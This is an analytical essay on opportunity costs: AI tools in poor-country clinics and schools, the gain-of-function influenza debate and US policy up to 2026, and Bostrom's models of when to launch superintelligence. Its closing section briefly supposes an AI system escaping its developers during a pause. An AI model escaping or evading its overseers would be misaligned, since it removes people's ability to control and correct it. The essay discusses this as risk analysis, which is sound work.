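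AI could make institutions better or worse. It can help a capable and honest government collect taxes or detect fraud, but it can also help a repressive one watch its citizens more cheaply, which leaves that government with less need to win their support with schools and hospitals. AI can't supply the political will to tax a powerful landowner. Rethink Priorities is most worried about trade, because automation threatens the factory and office jobs through which poor countries have grown or hoped to grow.

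The same organisation looked at health projects more closely in late 2025. *AI for Health*, by Emerson, Kudymowa and colleagues, reviewed 258 organisations that use AI in health. Just under half appeared to use what the review calls frontier AI, and only about a third of those worked in low- and middle-income countries. Another 94 advertised AI but seemed to use only basic machine learning. The review's definition of frontier AI covers language models in general, including many far less capable than the best of their time.

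Emerson and colleagues also modelled which uses of AI would improve health most for the money. Serving more patients usually mattered more than making each diagnosis slightly more accurate. A tool that saves a nurse ten minutes per patient lets her see more people if patients are queuing outside. Her extra time does much less good if the clinic is short of drugs or patients can't afford the bus fare.

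### Spreading models and building stronger ones

The trials measure benefits of spreading AI, which means getting existing models to more people in forms they can use. Most of the danger that worries critics of frontier AI comes from advancing AI, which means building models that can do what no earlier model could. If every company stopped training stronger models tomorrow, clinics in Nairobi could keep the tool they have, and thousands of other clinics could adopt it.

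| Benefit | AI behind it | What else it took |
|---|---|---|
| More breast cancers found in Sweden | A narrow tool for reading scans | Scanners, radiologists and cancer treatment |
| Better clinical notes in Kenya | A general-purpose model that already had stronger successors | Computers, digital records and trained staff |
| Higher mathematics scores in Sierra Leone | General-purpose models near the frontier in late 2025 | Devices, teacher training, lesson time and monitors |
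| Higher mathematics scores in Tennessee | Perhaps none beyond ordinary practice software | Daily sessions with a teacher |

Only the trial in Sierra Leone used models near the frontier, and even there a weaker model might have been enough. Oreopoulos and Low cite an earlier trial of Rori, a mathematics tutor on WhatsApp, in 11 Ghanaian schools. Pupils there gained about 0.36 standard deviations from two sessions a week.

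Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, some of it to serve customers. Ten billion dollars would pay for AI checks on 250 billion clinic visits at four cents each, or about 30 for every person alive. The price of running a model is therefore a minor obstacle to spreading AI in health care. A donor who wants to help more patients would do better to pay for staff, electricity and medicines as well.

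Supporters of frontier AI can reply that today's cheap models exist because companies once paid for expensive ones. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, a new model did it for 0.04 cents per question. The cost falls fastest just after a capability first appears. After two years, the decline slows to about fivefold a year.

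Suppose a new model gives much better medical advice but costs $10 per patient. If the price fell 13-fold a year, it would reach the Kenyan trial's four cents in a little over two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. At the fivefold rate, the wait would be about three and a half years. Clinics with poor internet connections may not have to wait much longer. In 2025, the best open models that could run locally on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

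The price of a model can thus fall within a few years to a level that poor clinics can afford. These figures cover only the cost of answering test questions, and a country may still need decades to train enough nurses or connect its villages to the grid. Still, poor users would eventually lose something if frontier development halted, because the models they would otherwise have had in 2029 or 2030 would not exist. How much they would lose depends on what those models could do that present ones can't.

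### Faster medicine for everyone

The best argument for stronger models is that they could help scientists discover new treatments. A clinic has to pay for AI advice for each patient, but researchers need to discover a malaria vaccine only once, and it can then protect children everywhere. Charities can't buy a vaccine until someone invents it. The trials in clinics and schools didn't test whether stronger models help scientists discover treatments, so they can't refute this argument.

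Suppose stronger models made a treatment that saves 200,000 people a year available four years sooner. That would save 800,000 lives, compared with 650,000 for the first $10 billion of charitable spending in the invented example above. If the extra spending on AI had a one-in-ten chance of making that difference, the expected gain would be 80,000 lives. The comparison depends almost entirely on this probability, which no one has measured.

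AI's record in mathematics makes the hope more credible. By late 2026 general-purpose models had solved some of the field's most famous problems, which earlier models could not do. This is evidence that more capable models can make discoveries that cheaper access to older models would not have produced. But a computer can check a proof without waiting for physical results, whereas a vaccine has to go through laboratory work, human trials and manufacturing. For similar reasons, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that physical research will have advanced less than digital research by the end of the decade.

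Some of the help may also come from narrow tools. Rethink Priorities names software that predicts protein shapes and software that screens possible drugs, and developers can improve both without building a stronger general-purpose model. A stronger model might do more, such as plan experiments across several fields.

Whether poor people would benefit also depends on which diseases companies work on. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. Companies neglect them because the patients have little money, and cheaper research would only partly solve this problem. If AI cut the cost of developing a drug from $1 billion to $300 million, a company would still lose money on one that earned $50 million. A government or foundation would have to cover the difference, though it might be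 much more willing to pay $250 million than $950 million.

### Harms to the same people

People in poor countries can also lose from AI. Rethink Priorities lists call-centre work, data entry and basic coding among the jobs at risk. Some economists had hoped such services would replace factory work as a way out of poverty, but AI is automating the entry-level tasks that new workers learn on. Automation could also lead companies to move factories back to rich countries, since cheap labour abroad matters less when machines do most of the work.

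An invented family illustrates how the two effects compare. A woman in Nairobi earns $300 a month in a call centre and supports four relatives. If an AI system takes over her work and she finds no other job, the family loses $3,600 a year. If the five of them make 20 clinic visits a year, all with AI support, that support would prevent one treatment failure every ten years at the central estimate from the Kenyan trial. The family would be worse off, but many more Kenyans visit clinics than work in call centres, so AI could still do more good than harm in the country as a whole.

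The net effect is not yet known. Rethink Priorities does not estimate how many jobs poor countries will lose, and the health benefits are uncertain too. Existing models can do some of this work, so spreading AI eliminates jobs as well as improving services. Stronger models would put more skilled jobs at risk, including jobs in the professional services that countries with good schools might otherwise sell abroad. A new medicine could outweigh those losses, but the workers would probably lose their wages years before the medicine reached them.

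## Whether safer research could replace dangerous pathogen experiments

The opportunity-cost argument is easier to test for pathogen research than for AI. The alternative to a risky influenza experiment is usually a safer influenza experiment, so the comparison doesn't require weighing very different kinds of benefit. The money is also more likely to go to the alternative. A shareholder who sells shares in an AI company will probably buy other shares, but an agency with a budget for influenza research can reject one project and fund another.

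### The ferret experiments

The debate began in 2011, when Fouchier's and Kawaoka's teams produced H5N1 bird flu that could spread between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. They wanted to know whether the wild virus could evolve to spread among people and cause a pandemic, and their results suggested it could. Selgelid recounts in *Gain-of-Function Research* that a US biosecurity advisory board first recommended publishing the papers without their methods. It later approved full publication of revised versions, which appeared in 2012. Influenza researchers also voluntarily paused such work from January 2012 to February 2013.

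Critics first worried mainly that someone might use the results to build a weapon. The debate then widened to include laboratory accidents, which can happen even when everyone means well and whose probability is easier to estimate. Fouchier called his strain "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Lipsitch and Galvani point out that the H1N1 influenza strain that spread around the world from 1977 to 2009 is thought to have come from a laboratory accident.

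### A rule from medical ethics

Lipsitch and Galvani base their case on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for human experiments that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. The code requires that the risk of an experiment never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem, and that its results be "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". The code protects the people who take part in an experiment, but Lipsitch and Galvani argue that its principles apply even more strongly to research that endangers the public, since a pandemic would reach people who never agreed to take part.

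Some critics of dangerous pathogen experiments ask what else the same resources could achieve. Suppose a dangerous project and a safer one each cost $2 million, and the safer one would bring 90% of the dangerous one's public health benefit. The remaining 10% then has to justify all of the extra risk.

One can object that society doesn't usually apply such a strict test. Planes endanger people on the ground who never agreed to the risk, yet airlines don't have to prove that trains couldn't do the same job. The test is convincing only if the risk to the public is unusually large, so the argument depends largely on an estimate of that risk.

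### The risk of an accident

Most of these experiments took place in laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second highest of four levels. Lipsitch and Galvani use an estimate of two staff infections per 1,000 laboratory-years at American laboratories of this kind. At that rate, a programme of ten laboratories running for ten years, or 100 laboratory-years, would have about an 18% chance of at least one infection (1 − 0.998^100), which they describe as "nearly 20%".

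An infected worker may not pass the virus to anyone. Lipsitch and Galvani cite an estimate that an influenza infection from a laboratory would have at least a 10% chance of spreading widely. If the chance of a laboratory infection is 18%, the 10% figure implies a roughly 2% chance of an infection that spreads widely.

They also cite simple models that put the chance of an outbreak from one infection anywhere between 5% and 60%. In such models, each infected person infects a random number of others, and a chain of infections can die out by luck while it is still short. This happens more often if most patients infect nobody and a few infect many. The choice of figure changes the result about elevenfold:

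| Chance that one infection leads to an outbreak | Chance of an outbreak from the ten-year programme |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 1% |
| 10% | about 2% |
| 60% | about 11% |

To compare this with the benefits, suppose that such an outbreak would kill a million people. The programme would then cause 20,000 deaths on average at the middle estimate, 10,000 at the lowest and 110,000 at the highest. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance of a natural influenza pandemic in the same decade, and that it would also kill a million people. That makes 250,000 deaths on average. To break even, the programme would have to reduce those deaths by 8% at the middle estimate and 44% at the highest, on top of any reduction that safer research could achieve with the same money. This target would be easier to reach if the knowledge stayed useful for more than ten years.

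The infection rate is uncertain too. It is an average, and Fouchier's defenders say his laboratory took precautions well beyond the standard for its level, including vaccinating its staff against H5N1. If such measures cut infections by 90%, the middle estimate would fall from 2% to 0.2%. But Lipsitch and Galvani warn that published results make it easier for less careful laboratories to do similar work. If 100 laboratories did such work for a decade at the original infection rate, the chance of an outbreak would be about 18%. These figures exclude the deliberate release of a virus.

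Lipsitch and Galvani asked for an impartial, quantitative assessment before any further experiments of this kind, rather than treating their own calculation as final. Still, they expected the assessment to find the influenza work unjustifiable.

### What the same resources could buy

Lipsitch and Galvani list nine safer lines of research, which fall into five groups:

| Safer research | Why an accident would matter less | What it could provide |
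|---|---|---|
| Computer models of viral proteins | There is no virus to escape | Physical explanations of how a virus adapts to people |
| Tests on single proteins, or on viruses that cannot reproduce | No chain of infection can start | Quick comparisons of many variants |
| Comparisons of natural viruses from birds and people | Researchers create no new pathogen | Traits that human viruses have in common |
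| Experiments with seasonal influenza | Many people already have some immunity | Evidence about transmission in a whole virus |
| Broader vaccines and faster vaccine production | The work doesn't require a new dangerous strain | Protection even if nobody predicted the right strain |

Most of the safer research costs less than creating a new pathogen, so the same budget would let researchers examine more variants. This matters because a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus's genes (epistasis). Mutations that helped one H5N1 strain bind to human receptors did not do so when researchers put them into more recent strains. A list of dangerous mutations drawn from a few laboratory viruses could therefore cause false alarms about some wild viruses and miss the danger in others.

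Supporters of the ferret experiments expected two practical benefits, better surveillance and better vaccines. On surveillance, Lipsitch and Galvani reply that health authorities could not make use of a list of mutations. Between 2008 and 2013, countries reported more than 1,580 outbreaks of highly pathogenic bird flu, involving over five million birds. In that time, the main American database received only about 1,400 H5N1 sequences from birds, and most were over eight months old when they became public. Even clear warnings did not always lead to action. Most live bird markets in China stayed open after another bird flu, H7N9, had infected people and spread through the air between ferrets.

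This objection is strong for surveillance as it was in 2014, but it would weaken if countries sequenced more viruses and shared the results within days, because a list of warning signs is more useful when people check for them often. Better surveillance is an alternative to the dangerous experiments, but it would also make their results more useful.

Lipsitch and Galvani note that developers have made many, perhaps all, existing vaccines without a detailed molecular understanding of how the disease spreads. Laboratories can explore only a few of the ways a virus might become transmissible, so a vaccine stockpiled against a laboratory strain might not match the one that emerges naturally. A universal influenza vaccine would remove the need to guess which strain will emerge.

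Lipsitch and Galvani concede that the alternatives have limits. Transmissibility is a property of the whole virus, so understanding it fully will eventually require experiments with intact viruses. They would use seasonal strains, because people would have some immunity if one escaped. But experiments with seasonal strains can't show directly whether H5N1 could become transmissible among people.

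### A rule that excludes almost nothing

American rules have included a test of alternatives since 2013, when the government adopted frameworks for experiments on H5N1 and H7N9. In 2017 it extended the test to all enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Projects had to satisfy eight principles, the fourth of which required that there be no feasible, equally effective and less risky way "to address the same question".

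Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, argues that this wording excludes almost no experiments. Scientists shape their questions around their methods, so a different method nearly always answers a slightly different question. Suppose a team wants to know which changes would let a particular H5N1 strain spread among mammals. Comparing hundreds of natural viruses would show which kinds of change tend to matter, and that might be more useful to a health ministry. But it wouldn't identify the exact changes for that strain, so it wouldn't count as a replacement under the rule.

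Evans does find a case where the rule would work. If researchers only want to know whether a virus with an altered surface protein can bind to human receptors, they can use a weakened virus or the protein alone. He thinks such cases are rare among the disputed experiments.

Evans would rather ask whether another project serves the same goals, and he considers four objections to this approach. One is that officials shouldn't judge which scientific question is more worth answering. Evans replies that funders routinely do this when they set priorities. Defenders of the experiments also cite benefits for vaccines and surveillance to justify them, so they can hardly object when a funder asks what else would produce those benefits.

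Another objection is based on scientific freedom. Evans accepts that this freedom has value for its own sake, but notes that society already limits it where research endangers others, as in experiments on human subjects. Steering a researcher towards a related question is a mild restriction by comparison.

The advisory board whose recommendations led to the 2017 principles had more loosely asked reviewers to look for methods that give "the same or very similar information". A defender of the rule could tell officials to read it that way. Evans answers that similarity depends on what the information is for. Few other experiments will do if the goal is to identify one exact sequence in wild birds, but many will if the goal is to learn which dangerous changes are likely in nature, and some may do it better.

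Contrary to the last objection, the separate principle that benefits must justify risks is not enough to exclude bad experiments, because a project can pass that test and still be the wrong choice. Suppose a dangerous experiment would save 10,000 lives on average and kill 2,000 people through accidents, for a net gain of 8,000 lives. A safer project with the same budget would save 9,000 and kill ten, for a net gain of 8,990. The dangerous experiment could still be funded under the 2017 rules, because its benefits are five times its risks and it answers a question that the safer project doesn't, even though the safer project would save a net 990 more lives.

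### How often the dangerous work is irreplaceable

Evans cites the best available evidence on how often alternatives exist, a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for the government's review of gain-of-function research. The study found gain-of-function work uniquely useful for nine of the 24 scientific and public health goals it examined for influenza, and for three of the 13 it examined for the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

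For about two thirds of the 37 goals, then, other research could provide everything the experiments offered. But the other 12 are too many to dismiss. The count also gives every goal the same weight, and one irreplaceable contribution to a vaccine could be worth more than ten small ones. Still, an experiment that provides unique information, on smallpox for example, may be too dangerous to run.

Evans gives an example of work that might pass a stricter test. Researchers who study MERS need an animal that falls ill with it as people do, to try out treatments, and modifying the virus may be the best way to get one. The figures support Evans's proposal better than they support a ban or the 2017 rule. Under that proposal, a funder would compare each project with other ways of reaching the same goal, expect to find a good alternative in most cases, and approve some of the rest.

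### The case for the experiments

The best argument for the ferret experiments is that they showed H5N1 could gain the ability to spread among mammals. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall and his colleagues argue that other methods can suggest that a virus might gain a dangerous ability, but only a gain-of-function experiment can demonstrate it. Such a demonstration can help governments decide whether to spend money on H5N1 vaccines, which are worth much more if the virus can spread among mammals, or on preparing for other viruses.

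Kawaoka argued in *Nature* in 2012 that refusing to study such changes would be irresponsible, because they may also arise in the wild. On this argument, delay also carries a risk. That is a good reason to study transmission urgently, but Lipsitch and Galvani want to study it too. To answer them, a defender of the dangerous experiments has to show that the safer methods would be slower or miss something important.

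Fouchier answered safety concerns by saying that his work had received all the necessary biosafety approvals. Anthony Fauci, then head of the American institute for infectious disease research, agreed that the scientists had worked "under the safest and most secure conditions". Critics wanted an independent assessment, partly because Fauci's institute belonged to the government department that had sponsored most such experiments. Some also wanted the work confined to laboratories at the highest biosafety level. Opponents of this restriction replied that it would raise costs, slow research and shut out scientists in poorer countries.

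In 2023 more than 150 virologists defended their field in a joint commentary, *Virology under the Microscope*. They explained that gain-of-function methods are part of ordinary virology and that American researchers already worked under several layers of oversight. They feared that public anger over the origins of Covid-19 would lead to rules that hampered useful work. Their warning is most relevant to broad rules, because a rule limited to experiments that could create a pandemic strain would not affect most virology.

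### Degrees of acceptability

The 2017 principles work as a checklist, and a project that fails one of them fails altogether. Selgelid, who wrote his analysis for the same government review, prefers a scale. He proposes eight criteria, and a project can do better or worse on each:

- how important the research question is;
- how likely the project is to answer it and to bring benefits that outweigh the risks;
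- how confident one can be that no less risky research would be equally beneficial, and how far the team has reduced the risks;
- how manageable the remaining risks are;
- how fairly the risks and benefits are shared, and whether anyone would compensate the victims of an accident;
- how well the decision reflects the values of the public;
- how good the evidence is;
- how far other countries accept the research.

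The criterion about less risky research avoids the problem that Evans identified, because Selgelid asks whether safer research could bring equal benefit, rather than whether it could answer the same question. The criterion is also a matter of degree, so a safer project that would bring 90% of the benefit counts heavily against the dangerous one, even though it would not count on a checklist that required an equally good alternative.

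The fairness criterion considers who bears the risks and who receives the benefits, which a sum of expected deaths leaves out. An escaped influenza virus could kill a farmer in Laos, whose country would be among the last to receive a vaccine, while most of the benefits went to countries that can afford large stockpiles. Selgelid finds broad agreement in the literature that the public should be involved, both among critics such as Lipsitch and in articles by Fauci and Casadevall.

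Even with a scale, a funding agency has to approve or reject each project. Selgelid would have the agency support only work as close as possible to the acceptable end, but two honest committees could draw the line in different places. A checklist is cruder, but scientists can predict its results more easily.

### From a pause to a ban

In 2014, after accidents with anthrax, smallpox and H5N1 in government laboratories, the Obama administration paused federal funding for some gain-of-function experiments. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. According to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the pause first stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. Researchers could continue some work, including the search for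 an animal model of MERS. The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department adopted the eight principles.

The White House replaced the 2017 rules for risky pathogen research in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more experiments would need special review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal. People on both sides of the debate were fairly satisfied. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) quote Lipsitch, who gave the policy an A minus and complained mainly that the public would learn too little about the projects under review. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist who has warned against impeding useful research, also welcomed the policy. She thought its success would depend on how officials interpreted it.

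On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacing the policy within 120 days. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous gain-of-function research" (*Implementation Update*, 2025). In June it issued a notice on terminating or suspending existing projects. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts feared that its vague wording would stop low-risk studies with high potential benefits.

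Later events partly supported them. NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 that concerned tuberculosis, many of them basic studies of the bacterium. An NIH official listed another 172 awards for possible suspension. Tuberculosis already circulates widely, so most research on it has little to do with creating a new pandemic virus. The suspensions also weaken the assumption that a public funder will move money to a better use. An agency can stop a project without funding a safer one, and the public then loses the benefits of both.

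The new policy was due in September 2025 but came out on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of such work.

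U.S. government policy bans federal funding for research that aims at any of seven dangerous outcomes or is likely to produce one. It also covers projects that merely could lead to one. Agencies may fund such a project after an independent board confirms that it falls outside the ban. The researchers must submit an assessment of risks and benefits and a plan for changing the experiment to keep it outside the ban. The board should normally decide within 90 days, or within 30 in urgent cases. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their funding for up to five years.

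The ban applies to federal money. Institutions that receive such money must report similar work they do with other funds, but they don't have to stop it. Purely computational research is mostly exempt. A group of officials will consider whether to restrict private funding too.

Evans thought the fourth principle of 2017 too weak to exclude much, but the 2026 policy drops it instead of strengthening it. Reviewers now have to decide whether an experiment is too dangerous, but nobody has to ask whether a safer one would serve the same purpose. The ban may therefore cover an irreplaceable experiment, although under a footnote, officials are to weigh any contribution to vaccines and treatments against the possible harm. A project just outside the ban can also get funding even if a safer one would be more useful.

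Scientists' reactions were mixed. Lipsitch says in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) is more critical, warning that stopping the listed categories of research would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, instead proposes spending more on facilities and training so that the research can go ahead safely. Better facilities would lower the infection rate in Lipsitch and Galvani's calculation, but they wouldn't make it any safer for a careless laboratory abroad to use the published results.

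In late 2026 the policy was in force, but much of the guidance for implementing it was still missing. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that NIH had flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to publish their guidance. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still told researchers to wait for it. By then, some projects had been paused for well over a year.

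## What it costs to delay a beneficial technology

The research that American agencies paused in 2025 included work on tuberculosis, and pausing a study can delay a treatment, so that more people die in the meantime. This is the simplest form of argument B, that delay does harm. The argument becomes controversial when the technology could also kill people, most of all with superintelligence, which might cure most diseases or wipe out humanity.

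### Lives that never begin

Bostrom (2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own. The supercluster has roughly ten trillion stars, and their energy is going unused. If ten billion people could live around each star, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10^29 potential lives a second.

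On the impersonal view, which counts possible future lives, Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, and makes it priority "number one, two, three and four". Existential risk is the risk of a disaster that destroys intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripples its potential. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses about 1% of the possible lives. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point also loses 1% of them on average. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point would therefore justify a delay of ten million years, or more if the stars last longer. No government could hold back a technology for even a thousandth of that time.

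The calculation assumes that the delay itself is safe. If nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a ten-year delay carries about a 1% chance. Superintelligence might remove those dangers sooner if it weren't delayed, so someone who holds the impersonal view could want to move fast for the sake of safety.

On the person-affecting view, the trillions of unborn people don't count. Extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of people who exist, and Bostrom put that loss at about 40 years for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. He thought this was comparable in scale to poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would no longer outrank everything else.

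Speed also matters more on this view, because a technology that halts ageing might arrive in time for some people alive today. On the impersonal view, it hardly matters whether it arrives in 2050 or 2150, as long as it arrives. But a woman who is 60 now needs it within her lifetime, so she has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the near certainty of dying of old age if progress is slow.

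### An operation on everyone

Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence quantifies that choice. Bostrom compares developing AI to operating on a heart patient who will die without surgery. The best time to operate depends on how fast her condition is getting worse, whether a better surgeon will be available later, and how much she would enjoy life afterwards. He rejects the common comparison of AI with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play roulette loses nothing.

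The first model offers only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy minus the age of the median person. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

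(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%. It would rise again to 67% if life after the launch were also twice as good.

In a discussion of his paper on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, Bostrom explains that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. One commenter points out that the formula gives the same result for a 97% chance of killing everyone as for the certainty of killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, which most people would call a monstrous crime. Bostrom replies that the simple model leaves out how gains and losses are spread, and that there may be reasons to judge deliberate killing differently from letting technology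 advance. Both points are good reasons not to treat life expectancy as the only thing that matters.

### How long to wait

The choice between now and never leaves out the most attractive option, which is to wait until the technology is safer. In Bostrom's second model, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Meanwhile everyone has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, or 2.5%. The best delay, in years, is

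*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the initial risk and *r* is the rate at which it falls (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). The yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before a successful launch and *m*₁ after it. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by two percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and so losing an 80% chance of a very long life, which is an expected loss of two percentage points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so the best delay is only about eight months.

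| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at start: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research makes steady but not rapid progress. Waiting achieves little if progress is very slow, and a long delay is unnecessary if progress is so fast that the work is soon done.

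Bostrom then adds three complications. First, discounting gives less weight to benefits the later they come. At a discount rate of 3% a year, most of the 1,400 years count for little, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight, so the best delay gets longer. Second, if life after the launch is twice as good as life now, people gain more from an early launch, so the best delay gets shorter. Third, an extra decade may be worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. Few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. Allowing for this lengthens the best delay again.

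The effect of these changes depends on the pace of safety research. The table shows the best delay for a starting risk of 50% as Bostrom adds one complication after another:

| Model | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | No delay |
| With discounting | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| And a better life after launch | 6.7 years | No delay |
| And extra years worth less | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

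Bostrom concludes that such changes don't overturn the basic result. That is fair for the middle column, but if safety research is slow, the recommendation varies between launching at once and waiting a generation. Even after the 8.4-year delay, the launch has a 21% chance of killing everyone.

People also differ in how long they can wait. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill may not survive a ten-year delay, and someone who is miserable has less to lose. If society gives extra weight to the worse off, as many ethical theories recommend, Bostrom thinks the best launch date is earlier. He also considers the opposing view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On that view, the young have the strongest claim and the delay should be much longer.

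Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show what risk they would accept on behalf of their grandchildren.

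### Move fast, then pause

The models so far assume that developers could launch superintelligence today. A more detailed one separates the years before artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. After a few months or years, they would have solved the easier problems and progress would slow again.

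In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until it arrives. Risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for another year, before the rate returns to 5%. The best pause is nine months if the initial risk is 20%. If the initial risk is 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and a risk of about 20% remains at launch.

If people could also bring AGI forward, doing so would be best in many scenarios. Under Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", people facing an initial risk of 50% would build AGI immediately instead of in five years, then pause for the same 1.3 years.

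This advice depends heavily on the burst of safety progress, which is a plausible assumption rather than a finding. In the model, AI can kill everyone only at launch, but a real system might escape from its developers during the pause, or somebody might steal it. Bostrom allows for some of this by considering a world in which near-AGI systems make war or new bioweapons more likely. That danger shortens the best pause, but it could equally be a reason not to hurry towards such systems.

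Bostrom also models safety tests that help people decide when to launch. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it fails, rather than to set a date in advance. He notes that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

### One year, counted in lives

A simpler calculation compares only the number of deaths. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75% of the 8.3 billion now alive. If superintelligence would end all of these deaths immediately, launching it a year later would mean 62 million more deaths. Since extinction would kill 8.3 billion people, the delay would prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points.

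If a year of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, it saves 166 million lives on average, well over twice the number lost to the delay. If it lowers the risk from 2% to 1.8%, it saves only 17 million, fewer than the delay loses. The same proportional reduction in risk can therefore justify a delay when AI is very dangerous but not when it is already fairly safe.

The figure of 62 million is an upper limit, because superintelligence would not prevent every accident or murder and would save nobody if the launch went wrong. If it could prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would mean 31 million more deaths, and the threshold would fall below 0.4 points. Introducing new treatments gradually would not reduce the loss much, because every stage would still come a year later, though other medical progress might make up some of the difference. The figure also gives the death of a 90-year-old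 the same weight as the death of a child. If AI brought better health but not very long lives, most of the people who died during the delay would lose fewer years than the average victim of extinction.

Bostrom's models make waiting look worse than this count does. He assumes everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year because that gives an average of 40 more years of life. But most people die old, and only 0.75% of the world's population now dies each year. With 0.75% in his formula, the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to about 11 years. The true figure would be a little lower, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The correction matters less in the version with discounting and a better life after launch, where the best delay grows from zero to about two and a half years.

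### How a pause can go wrong

A year's delay achieves nothing if nobody uses it to make AI safer, and Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. He lists 14 ways in which this might happen, though he doesn't estimate how likely they are:

- A pause may come too early. If nothing bad happens, people may refuse to support another one when it would be more useful.
- Rules may add paperwork without reducing the serious risks, and take up the time of people who could have worked on safety.
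- An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military projects.
- Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI leaps forward when it ends and nobody has had time to adapt.
- Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful system of surveillance, which a future government could abuse.
- A temporary pause could become permanent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may prefer to wait another year every time the question comes up.

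The effects of a pause also depend on who carries it out. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading developer using its head start for extra safety work, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though that may happen within a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to bring bureaucracy or military control. An international ban with good inspections could prevent some of these problems, but it would be the hardest to end. Bostrom sees some promise in a limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time.

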